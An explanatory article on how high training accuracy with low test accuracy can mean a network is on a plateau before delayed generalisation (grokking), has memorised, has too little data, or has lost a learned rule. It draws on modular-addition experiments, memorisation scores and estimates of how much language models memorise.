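# Telling harmful overfitting from memorisation and delayed generalisation in neural networks

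## What high training accuracy with low test accuracy leaves open

A machine learning model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The textbook explanation is that the model has stored the examples instead of learning what they have in common, and the textbook remedy is to stop training sooner. But Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described small neural networks that overfitted for a very long time and then began to get new examples right, with no change except more training. Later work described networks that get new examples right for a while and then lose the ability. High training accuracy with low test accuracy therefore fits several different states of a network, and the sensible response depends on which one it is.

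### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. The networks discussed here are classifiers, which take an example as input and assign a probability to each possible answer. The answer with the highest probability is the prediction. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, a program runs the network on examples with known correct answers (labels) and adjusts every weight to bring the outputs closer to the labels.

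The examples used to adjust the network's weights form the training set. The test set is a separate group of examples that never influence the weights, so it shows how well the network does on new inputs. Practitioners often set aside a third group, the validation set, for decisions such as when to stop training. Most papers on grokking hold out only one set and call it either the test set or the validation set.

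Accuracy is the share of examples that the network predicts correctly. The chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is one in 97 if there are 97 equally common answers. Loss is a finer measure, and training works to reduce it. It is usually cross-entropy, the average of −ln q over the examples, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. If q is 0.4 and every other answer has a lower probability, the prediction is correct and the loss on that example is 0.92. If q rises to 0.999, the prediction is still correct, but the loss falls to 0.001.

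Training can therefore keep changing a network's weights after it reaches perfect training accuracy, as long as some loss remains. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that a network that gets every training example right can have any loss between zero and that of a uniform guess, which for 97 possible answers is ln 97, or about 4.57.

Weight decay also acts on the weights, shrinking them all by a small fraction at every step. A closely related version adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. Both versions counteract the effect of minimising cross-entropy, which pushes the weights to grow because larger weights make the network's correct answers more confident.

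### An addition table with missing entries

The standard test case is modular addition, which *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares to adding hours on a clock face, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The running example uses a clock with p = 97 positions. The inputs a and b run from 0 to 96, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. Of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs, 30% (2,823) are used for training and the other 6,586 for testing. Random guessing would get 1/97 of the test pairs right, which is about 1%, or 68 pairs.

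The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 12 comes after 11. Power and colleagues liken the task to a Sudoku, in which the solver fills the blanks of a table from the entries already there. A network can get all the training pairs right by storing 2,823 separate answers, or by some internal procedure equivalent to the rule. Stored answers alone don't help it fill the blanks. If it also treated a + b and b + a alike, it would get roughly 30% of the test pairs right, because that share appear in reverse order in the training set. A test score of 1% means that the network's predictions do not reflect even this much of the structure.

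Power and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on a dozen tables of this kind. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. They turned off weight decay in this run to show how late generalisation can begin. In a comparison on another table, weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other interventions.

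The delay also depended strongly on the amount of data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the step budget, even with 95% of the table in the training set. The data was effectively random to these networks, although the operation follows a definite rule.

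In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) varied the training settings of small networks learning modular addition and division. A network counted as having fitted its data at 99% training accuracy and as having generalised at 95% test accuracy. Of 356 completed runs, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps, with a gap between fitting and generalising that ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. The other 59 had not generalised when training ended, though some might have done so with a little more training.

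### Four runs with the same scores

The following four training runs are hypothetical, though similar runs appear in the literature. In each run, the checkpoint (a copy of the weights) saved at step 50,000 has 100% training accuracy and about 1% test accuracy.

Run A trains on the 2,823 correctly labelled pairs with weight decay. It fitted them by step 1,000 and will generalise around step 120,000. It is now on a plateau, the period between fitting the training data and the rise in test accuracy. That rise will be an example of delayed generalisation, a large gain in test accuracy long after the network has fitted the training data.

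In run B, every answer in the table has been replaced with a random number from 0 to 96. The entries are unrelated, so no method can be expected to get more than about 1% of the blanks right. The network has memorised the training examples, which means it gets each one right only because that example was in the training set. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained networks on random labels to obtain networks that only memorised.

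Run C has correct labels but only 500 training pairs. There is a rule to learn, but too few pairs for training to learn it. Varma and colleagues argue that below a critical dataset size, a network can store the answers with smaller weights than it needs to implement the rule, so weight decay favours storing them. For addition modulo 113, they put the critical size somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 possible pairs.

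The number of training examples can be misleading, however. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained on half of the table for p = 97, which is normally enough for grokking, but kept each pair (a, b) on the same side of the split as its mirror image (b, a). Test accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions. By a rough calculation, a random half of the table covers about 3,500 distinct sums if mirror images count as one, while the mirrored half covers about 2,400. A training set that looks large enough can therefore contain too little information, leaving a run in the same position as run C.

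Run D trained on the same data as run A and reached almost 100% test accuracy at step 20,000. By step 50,000 it had lost the rule but still answered every training example correctly. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, observed this kind of loss in a small transformer trained on modular addition for far longer than usual. They call it anti-grokking and note that it superficially resembles the period before grokking. Tian and colleagues use the same word for the result on their mirrored split, where the network never learned the rule. Varma and colleagues produced a related loss, ungrokking, by taking a network that had already generalised and training it further on a much smaller dataset.

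| Run | Past test accuracy | If training continues unchanged | Inside the network | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plateau before delayed generalisation | Always near chance | Rises to nearly 100% | Stored answers, with the rule taking shape | Train on |
| B: memorisation, no rule to learn | Always near chance | Stays near chance | Stored answers only | Stop |
| C: memorisation, too little data | Always near chance | Stays near chance | Stored answers, perhaps faint traces of the rule | Get more data |
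| D: rule learned, then lost | Nearly 100% at an earlier checkpoint | Uncertain | A damaged or displaced rule, perhaps with usable remains | Restore the earlier checkpoint |

Each action helps only some of the runs. Another 100,000 steps would fix run A but waste computing time on runs B and C. More data would fix run C and probably shorten the wait in run A, but it would not help run B, where the new labels would be as arbitrary as the old ones. Restoring an earlier checkpoint helps only run D, because the other three have no good checkpoint. Run D is also the only run whose accuracy record clearly shows harmful overfitting, which is fitting that makes predictions on new data worse than a stated comparison. The comparison here is the same network at step 20,000.

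Run D is easy to identify if the experimenter kept a log of test accuracy. Runs A, B and C have the same history and differ in how they would behave with later training, in their data or inside the network. The usual vocabulary does not help much either. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) defines a memorising solution as one whose training loss is close to that of the true function but whose loss on the whole task is far higher. All four checkpoints could meet that definition. Prakash and Martin object, with some justification, that memorisation has no precise operational definition and that people mostly infer it from the scores.

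Networks with equally poor test scores can differ greatly in their internal states. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) studied modular-addition networks whose accuracy collapsed after grokking. They replaced the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into an answer, with a new one fitted on the training examples alone. The new layer got 98–100% of held-out pairs right at selected collapsed checkpoints, but about 1% or less at checkpoints from the plateau before grokking. Training accuracy also fell in these collapses, so they don't match run D exactly, but they show that a network can fail on the test set while its internal state still holds most of what it needs to answer correctly.

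Held-out accuracy can rise sharply while training metrics barely change. In 20 small networks trained on addition modulo 31, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan examined a window chosen in advance, from step 4,500 to step 12,000. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout and training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

A network may also have a learnable rule and enough data but fail to generalise because of its training settings, a case the four runs do not cover. Pearce and colleagues found, on a simpler task, that a model with too little weight decay stays stuck with its memorised answers, while one with too much learns nothing. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise reports that weight decay was the dominant factor and worked only within a limited range. Such a run would have the same prospects as run C despite having the same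 data as run A, and the remedy would be to change a setting.

### Why stopping early fails for run A

Early stopping is the classical defence against overfitting. The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describe it as ending training before the model fits the training data as well as it could, and using a held-out set to decide when to stop. In practice, that often means tracking the validation loss and keeping the checkpoint where it was lowest.

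In Power and colleagues' division run, validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again. Loss can rise even when accuracy is already at chance, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes and the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers. An engineer who stopped at the first minimum would have kept the weights from around step 100, with test accuracy at chance. Training programs usually stop only after a set number of steps without improvement, called the patience. Here the patience would have needed to be roughly 100,000 steps, at least a hundred times as many as the network took to fit its training data.

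Early stopping suits run D because it preserves the checkpoint worth restoring. It does no harm in runs B and C, which would not generalise with more training. But researchers have to decide whether to stop before they know which of these runs they have, and according to the course notes, grokking makes it unclear whether early stopping is always good practice.

A similar problem occurs in language tasks. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) compares early stopping with much longer training on two grammatical exercises, turning statements into questions and inflecting verbs for tense. With early stopping, average accuracy on the generalisation set, which was built to test whether the networks had learned sentence structure, was below 40% on the first exercise and below 50% on the second. Long training raised it to nearly 90% and nearly 80%. The networks already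 did well on the separate validation set, which resembled the training data. That is a milder situation than run A's, but stopping early likewise meant missing the later improvement in generalisation.

Researchers disagree about how relevant run A is outside such experiments. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets, that researchers who produce it elsewhere typically do so by starting from artificially large weights, and that it is not a practical concern in training frontier models. Pearce and colleagues are more open to its wider relevance, and cite reports of grokking on images, text and tabular data within certain ranges of settings. When a network is trained on 30% of a modular addition table with weight decay, further training will probably raise test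 accuracy. On an ordinary dataset, a large gap between training and test accuracy is much more likely to be harmful overfitting, so a proposal to keep training should rest on some evidence beyond the two scores.

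## Memorisation, and why it need not do harm

Researchers use the word memorisation for at least three things. A network may fit labels that follow no rule, as in run B, which shows that it can store arbitrary answers. In the strict sense, a network memorises a training example when it gets that example right only because the example was in the training set. A language model may also repeat a passage of its training text word for word, which is verbatim recall. Researchers used to equate memorisation with the gap between training and test performance. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the subject, calls that definition dated, because memorising certain examples can improve performance on new data.

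A network can do any of these things without predicting worse on new data. Runs A, B and C fail on the test pairs because they lack a working rule, not necessarily because they have stored answers.

### Fitting labels that follow no rule

The best-known demonstration comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both the random labels and the true ones. Test accuracy was about 86% after training on the true labels and about 10%, or chance, after training on the random ones. They used the same training settings for both, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection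 with 1,000 classes, another network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

These results were hard to explain with the classical theory, which attributes good test performance to a limit on what a model can fit. The same network could fit any labels, yet it did well on new photographs when trained on labels that made sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise concludes from the experiment that deep networks are not a simple class of models, even in an effective sense, although they generalise well on natural data.

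In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replied to Zhang and colleagues that a network's ability to store random labels does not show that it stores true labels in the same way. Arpit's group defined memorisation as whatever networks do when trained on noise, then looked for the same behaviour on real data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network for a single pass through the data, from 100 different starting points. With real images, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random noise in place of the images, the examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance. Easy examples suggest that the network was learning shared patterns, since storing each example separately would make them all about equally hard. Enlarging the dataset also lengthened training much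 more for noisy data than for real data.

When Arpit and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. The network learned the common patterns first and the exceptions later. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, could make networks slower to fit random labels without greatly reducing their accuracy on real data.

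That order is the reverse of run A, where the network memorises the answers first and learns the rule later. More recent experiments suggest that the order depends on the amount of data and the size of the network. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) describes small transformers trained to write out a 6-by-6 table of scores that a fixed procedure computes from two five-letter strings. Each table came with four random bits, which the network could only memorise. With few training examples, accuracy on the tables and on the random bits rose at about the same time, while validation accuracy stayed low. With many examples, the network got the tables right before the random bits, although the tables are much longer.

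Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared how long a network takes to generalise on modular division with how long a network of the same size takes to fit an equally large set of random labels. Small networks learned division faster than they could fit random labels, and they generalised without a plateau. Larger networks fitted random labels much faster. A consistent plateau appeared at roughly the size at which the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset. Song and Ye acknowledge that some memorisation may also take place during the time they count as generalisation, so the two measurements do not cleanly separate memorisation from generalisation.

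### A score for dependence on one example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the strict sense of the word into a number. For training example i, the memorisation score is

score(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i).

The rest of the training set is the same in both terms. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Feldman treats a label as memorised if its score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

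Suppose the pair (60, 50), with answer 13, is in the training set of run A. At step 50,000 the network gets it right, so the first probability is about 1. To find the second, an experimenter would remove the pair, train many new networks on the other 2,822 pairs and stop them at the same step. For these networks (60, 50) is a test pair, and they get about 1% of test pairs right, so the score is about 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. By step 150,000 the network has learned the rule. Networks trained without the pair for the same number of steps also answer 13, so the score is close to zero. The weights might still store the answer, but the correct prediction no longer depends on training on that pair.

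In run D the memorisation score is near zero at step 20,000, when the network has learned the rule. By step 50,000 the network has lost the rule, and the score is back at about 0.99 if the retrained networks have lost it too. The score therefore does not distinguish run A from run D. Runs B and C also have scores of about 0.99.

This follows from Feldman's general result that the score, averaged over the training examples and then over possible training sets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. On the plateau, training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 1%, so the gap is 99 percentage points. An experimenter who already knows both accuracies learns nothing more about the state of the network from the average score.

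The scores of individual examples can still be informative. For example, suppose a network treats a + b and b + a alike but has learned nothing else about addition. If (50, 60) is in the training set, the network can answer (60, 50) without training on it, so the score of (60, 50) is near zero. A pair whose mirror image is missing from the training set has a score of about 0.99.

Calculating the scores exactly takes a great deal of computation. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimate that reasonably precise scores for 50,000 examples would require millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example is then in the training set of many networks and absent from that of many others, so the same networks can be used to estimate all the scores.

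This shortcut could mislead for modular addition. Seventy per cent of run A's training set is 1,976 pairs, or 21% of the table instead of 30%. The wait for generalisation grows steeply as data becomes scarcer, so the networks trained on these smaller sets might all still be on the plateau at a step when a network trained on the full set would already have learned the rule. The estimated scores would then be high for a network whose true scores are near zero.

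### When rare examples are worth memorising

Feldman also used the score to argue that memorisation can be necessary for good predictions when data has a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings. A training set of n photographs will contain some kinds only once.

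A kind of photograph that appears once in the training set may be moderately rare, making up about 1 in n of all photographs. New photographs of that kind will then turn up at a noticeable rate, and a network that has memorised the single example may recognise them. Or the photograph may be so unusual that its kind will practically never recur, in which case memorising it is useless. Because a single appearance is not enough to distinguish the two cases, a learning algorithm can only learn the useful one-off examples by memorising the useless ones as well.

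In the simplest version of Feldman's model, where all labels are correct, this reasoning gives a lower bound on the error:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the algorithm gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the expected true frequency of an item that appears exactly once in the training set. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training examples, in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. Each one-off example that the algorithm fails to fit then adds at least 0.47/n to the error. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, so an algorithm that does not fit them well has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%.

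The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a one-off example is mislabelled, the algorithm has no similar examples to check it against, so trusting the label is still the best policy as long as most labels on one-off examples are right. If the mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, the other examples reveal the correct label, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

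Feldman and Zhang tested these ideas on ImageNet, a dataset of real photographs. About 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen examples lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but if memorised examples were useless, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

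Feldman and Zhang then searched for pairs in which one memorised training image noticeably raised the chance of getting one test image right. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those test images depended noticeably on only one training image. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, they removed all the training images that belonged to such pairs and retrained the network 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of this loss came from the affected test images, on which accuracy fell from about 72% to 45%.

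The effect is probably smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in different photographs. Feldman and Zhang also chose the training images by their effect on this test set, so the loss would probably be smaller on a new test set.

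In experiments by Arpit and colleagues, dropout reduced the fitting of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data, which seems to count against Feldman. Feldman replies that most of the networks in those experiments still fitted the real training data almost perfectly, with test accuracy of 78% at most, so they must have memorised many real labels, even if they were slower to memorise random ones. Only two techniques left some of the real training data unfitted, and they were also the ones for which test accuracy clearly fell along with the ability to fit random labels. This is a good reply, although it relies on a comparison that Arpit and colleagues did not design for the purpose.

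Later work extends the argument. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes an information-theoretic proof that an algorithm must memorise one-off examples to come close to the lowest possible error. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports an experiment with handwritten digits in which one digit was rare. Across 100 networks trained on random subsets of the data, the presence of a particular rare example often had a large effect on the loss.

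Modular addition has no long tail of this kind, because every pair is equally common and a single rule covers them all. Feldman's argument therefore gives no reason to value the answers that run A stores during its plateau. It does explain why high memorisation scores on ordinary photographs are not a sign of a problem.

### Stored errors beside a working rule

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, showed that a network can memorise many wrong answers and still learn the rule. They used addition modulo 97, with half of the 9,409 pairs for training. In their main example, they replaced 35% of the training labels, about 1,650, with random numbers and left the test labels correct. Their network was simpler than a transformer, with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, and they trained it to minimise squared error instead of cross-entropy.

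Without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the test pairs and the training labels, including the wrong labels. Doshi and colleagues call this coexistence. With weight decay set to 5, the network still answered the test pairs correctly but reproduced only some of the wrong labels. It gave the true sum for the other mislabelled pairs. With weight decay set to 15, it reproduced almost none of the wrong labels, and training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of training labels that were correct.

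They call these last two outcomes partial and full inversion, because test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. In a fourth outcome, which they call memorisation, the network fits its whole training set but stays at chance on the test set. This happens when there are too many wrong labels or too few training pairs. The phase boundaries are conventions, and for 35% wrong labels they are as follows.

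| Phase | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Answers to the mislabelled training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 90% or more | 90% or more | Mostly the wrong labels |
| Partial inversion | 90% or more | 70% to 90% | Some wrong labels, some true sums |
| Full inversion | 90% or more | Below 70% | Almost all true sums |
| Memorisation | Below 90% | 90% or more | Mostly the wrong labels |

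Accuracy can also be low on both sets, either because very heavy dropout keeps the network from learning enough or because very strong weight decay destroys a rule it has already learned.

Doshi and colleagues could look for the rule inside the network because they knew what a solution looks like. Each hidden neuron has 97 weights for the possible values of a, 97 for the values of b and 97 for the possible answers. In a neuron that helps to compute the sum, each set of 97 weights forms a regular wave when arranged in order of the numbers they correspond to, while in a neuron that stores individual answers the weights look irregular.

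To measure this regularity, they split each list into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the strengths of the components, the inverse participation ratio is

IPR = Σ|cₖ|⁴ / (Σ|cₖ|²)².

The ratio is 1 if a single component accounts for the whole list, and 1/97, or about 0.01, if all 97 components are equally strong. A neuron's overall value is the average of the ratios for its three lists. In the coexistence phase, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high values and one with low. Under partial inversion fewer neurons had low values, and under full inversion almost none did.

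The two groups of neurons seemed to have different roles, so Doshi and colleagues tested this by removing neurons one at a time from a trained network in the coexistence phase. When they removed the neurons with the lowest ratios first, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong labels, while accuracy on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, as in full inversion. When they started with the highest ratios instead, accuracy on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs fell, but the network continued to reproduce the wrong labels.

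The two experiments act as controls for each other. If removing neurons simply damaged the network, the order of removal should not have decided which ability disappeared. The second experiment also shows that the network relied on the rule for most of the correctly labelled training pairs and stored separate answers mainly for the exceptions.

By Feldman's definition, the mislabelled pairs in such a network should have scores of about 0.99, because a network that had not seen one of these random labels could only guess it. The correctly labelled pairs should score near zero. The average is about 0.35, yet training and test accuracy are both close to 100%. This is consistent with Feldman's result, because Feldman assumes that test labels contain errors at the same rate as training labels. With such errors in the test set, test accuracy would be about 65%. Accuracy on a clean test set therefore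 does not show that the network has memorised about a third of its training labels.

Weight decay and dropout both replaced storing neurons with rule-computing ones. With batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of neurons during training, the storing neurons remained, but the network learned to turn down their output. Doshi and colleagues also report that under such restraints the network first reaches high accuracy on both sets and then unlearns the wrong labels, so that training accuracy drops abruptly from 100% to about 65%. The drop occurs because the network now answers the mislabelled pairs correctly, though anyone who watched only training accuracy would take it for a failure.

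The phases also appeared with modular multiplication but were less robust under other conditions. With cross-entropy loss, inversion occurred only within a narrow range of weight decay, and networks with a more common type of neuron needed stronger restraints to generalise at all. In a network ten times as wide, the coexistence phase was smaller without weight decay. The ratio is useful only where researchers already know that the solution consists of regular waves, so it cannot directly identify memorising neurons in an image classifier or a language model.

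Within those limits, the experiment shows that memorisation and generalisation can coexist in one network. The network memorised about 1,650 wrong labels with almost no effect on its predictions for new pairs, which is a simple case of benign overfitting. Wrong labels did harm when there were so many of them, or so few correct ones, that the network never learned the rule.

### How much language models memorise

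The usual test of whether a language model has memorised a training passage is to give it the beginning and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that a correct continuation does not prove memorisation. A model that can add will complete a sum correctly even if it has never seen that sum, and a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any text.

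They therefore ran the same test on passages outside the training set. They trained their models on carefully deduplicated web text and prompted them with 32 tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. Models with very small training sets continued every training passage correctly. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate for unseen passages. At that point, successful continuation no longer indicated that the model had stored the passage. The result may not carry over to passages that occur many times in the training data, because the experiment excluded repetition.

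Morris and colleagues propose to measure memorisation in bits instead. A model that gives a text probability q can compress it to −log₂ q bits. The researchers compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the general patterns of the language. If a passage compresses to 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model holds about 50 bits of information about that passage. They call this unintended memorisation, to distinguish it from what the model has learned about language in general.

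To find the maximum, they trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so a model can compress it only by memorising it. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits of precision for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

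On real text, unintended memorisation rose with dataset size until the models reached their capacity. With still larger datasets, it fell and performance on new text improved. Morris and colleagues say that grokking begins at this point, but they compare models trained on datasets of different sizes rather than following a single network through training, as in run A.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter with an earlier one of about 2, based on invented facts, and gives a range of 2 to 4. Two newer studies mostly support this range. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-sequence test on a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.95 bits per parameter. They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, and found 2 to 3.4 bits per trained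 parameter. Measurements after 16,000 steps were 14–34% lower than after 256,000, so a short training run can understate capacity.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could learn a given number of random facts. Counting all parameters, they found that capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the older estimate. The number of facts grew exponentially with the width of the network, which looks like a very different result, but every new name also needed its own list of weights in an input table. With the most facts, this table held 99% of all the parameters.

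Basareh and colleagues also gave the networks facts with some structure, such as relations that hold in both directions. Structured facts needed smaller networks than random facts did, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, both kinds of fact needed networks of the same size. A network may therefore appear to store each fact separately because its training settings are poor, even though its data contains structure it could use.

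The training method also affects how much a model stores. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answers, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, only rewards answers the model produces itself. At equal accuracy, the model stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples with supervised fine-tuning as with GRPO. In a test with secret two-digit numbers planted in the training data, it stored 92% of the secret information with supervised fine-tuning and none with GRPO.

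Capacity estimates also apply to the addition table. Song and Ye measured about 0.785 bits per parameter in their small transformers, well below the figures for language models. By their counting method, the 2,823 answers in run A amount to about 18,700 bits, so a network of their type would need roughly 24,000 parameters to store them. A much smaller network could not have fitted run A's training data by storage alone, so it could not be on run A's plateau. But some of Song and Ye's networks had more than enough capacity to store their training answers and still generalised without delay, so enough capacity does not imply a plateau.

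## Delayed generalisation: how a network learns the rule after fitting the data

A network can plateau if it has enough capacity to store the training answers, but that capacity does not explain why the plateau ends. In run A, the network already gets every training pair right, yet it learns the rule with further training on the same pairs. Proposed explanations differ mainly on whether one internal solution replaces another and whether weight decay must drive the change.

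### Measuring the delay

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* defines the fitting time as the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and the generalisation time as the first step at which test accuracy does. The delay is the difference:

delay = generalisation time − fitting time.

In the study's reference run, a small network trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97 passed the training accuracy threshold at step 1,000 and the test accuracy threshold at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. Test accuracy then levelled off at about 99.35%, so the same run would have counted as a failure with a test threshold of 99.5%. Repetitions with different random starting weights had delays of 20,000, 26,000 and 210,000 steps, and one run had not generalised when training stopped at step 400,000.

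Test accuracy on the plateau was 19.9%, which the study describes as near chance, but chance is about 1%. The network probably scored above chance because it adds its internal vectors for a and b, so it cannot distinguish (a, b) from (b, a), and about 20% of the test pairs appear in reverse order in the training set.

A first crossing can also be temporary, as in run D, which passes 99% test accuracy and later falls back to 1%. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, define generalisation time as the first step after which accuracy never again drops below a chosen share of its highest value. By that definition, run D has no generalisation time unless it recovers. The definition also needs a minimum accuracy. Without one, a network that never gets beyond 1% could count as having generalised almost immediately, because 1% is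 its highest value.

Many late improvements are not grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that the term has no strict definition, but that researchers consider a curve more typical if the gap between fitting the training data and generalising is long, training accuracy is close to perfect and test accuracy rises abruptly. If training and test accuracy climb slowly together, the network is just learning slowly. If test accuracy is already high and only the test loss falls, the network is becoming more confident in correct answers. The term is also misleading when a network did well on ordinary held-out data throughout and a different ability improves later, such as resistance to inputs designed to fool it. The grammatical exercises described earlier belong to this last group.

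### Two solutions with different costs

Varma and colleagues explain the delay by comparing the size of the weights that two solutions need. They use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs. A memorising circuit stores the training answers, while a generalising circuit computes the rule. Both circuits output a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit, and it is more confident when that logit is further above the others.

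Once a network gets every training example right, minimising cross-entropy continues to enlarge its weights while weight decay shrinks them, until the two effects balance. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Strengthening a more efficient circuit raises confidence with a smaller increase in weight norm, so that circuit produces more of the output once the two effects balance.

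Generalisation is delayed if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. The memorising circuit forms first, so the network fits its training data but fails on the test set. As the generalising circuit develops, weight decay shifts the network from stored answers towards the rule, which can achieve the same training loss with smaller weights. Test accuracy rises when the rule's contribution to the logits outweighs the memorising circuit's wrong answers on new inputs.

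Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning with a model simple enough to write out in full. It has two fixed lookup tables and 113 possible answers. The generalising table is right on both training and test examples. The memorising table is right on the training examples and gives one confident wrong answer to each test example. Training adjusts only the strengths of the two tables, g and m, so the losses before weight decay are

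training loss = −ln [ e^(g+m) / (e^(g+m) + 112) ]

test loss = −ln [ e^g / (e^g + e^m + 111) ].

The training loss depends only on the sum g + m, so the training data do not determine how the total is divided between the two. The network gets a test example wrong while m is larger than g, and right once g is larger. Test accuracy therefore jumps from 0 to 100% when g overtakes m, although both strengths change smoothly.

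Weight decay determines how the total is divided between the generalising table's contribution, g, and the memorising table's, m. In the main simulation its penalty is proportional to g^(5/3) + 4m^(5/3), where the factor 4 gives the memorising table a larger penalty for the same contribution. Suppose g + m = 9. The penalty is about 156 if the memorising table supplies the total, 39 if the generalising table does, and 36 at its lowest, when g = 8 and m = 1. The final network in this model therefore keeps a weak memorising component, but the rule determines its predictions.

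Varma and colleagues controlled the speed of learning by making each strength the product of two factors and training the factors. Each table's first factor starts at zero and changes at a rate proportional to the second. The second factor starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising table, so the memorising table's first factor initially grows 200 times as fast.

| Simulation | Cost of the generalising table | Starting speed of the generalising table | Test loss |
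|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | Lower than memorising | Much slower | High at first, falls after a delay |
| Efficiency reversed | Higher than memorising | Much slower | Stays high |
| Equal speed | Lower than memorising | The same | Falls together with training loss |

In the main version, the generalising table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then took over. The simulations remove two of the three necessary conditions, the rule's efficiency and its slow start. They do not remove the third, the existence of a generalising solution, but run B shows that without it only the memorising solution would remain.

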